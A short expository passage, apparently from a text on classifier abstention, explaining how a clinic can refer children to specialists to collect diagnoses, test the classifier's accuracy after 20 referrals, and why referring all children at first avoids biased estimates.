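Abstaining can also help to collect those data. If the clinic records the specialist's diagnosis for each referred child, it can run the test described earlier after 20 referrals, and keep the classifier's predictions if at least 17 of the 20 are right. If the rule is right for 95% of children, each referral costs 7.5 more than a diagnosis by the classifier. The 20 referrals therefore cost an extra 150 in total, whereas referring every child indefinitely would keep adding 7.5 per child. The test works because the clinic refers all children at first. If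 it referred only the children whose diagnoses the classifier was least confident about, it would not learn how often the classifier is wrong when it is confident.
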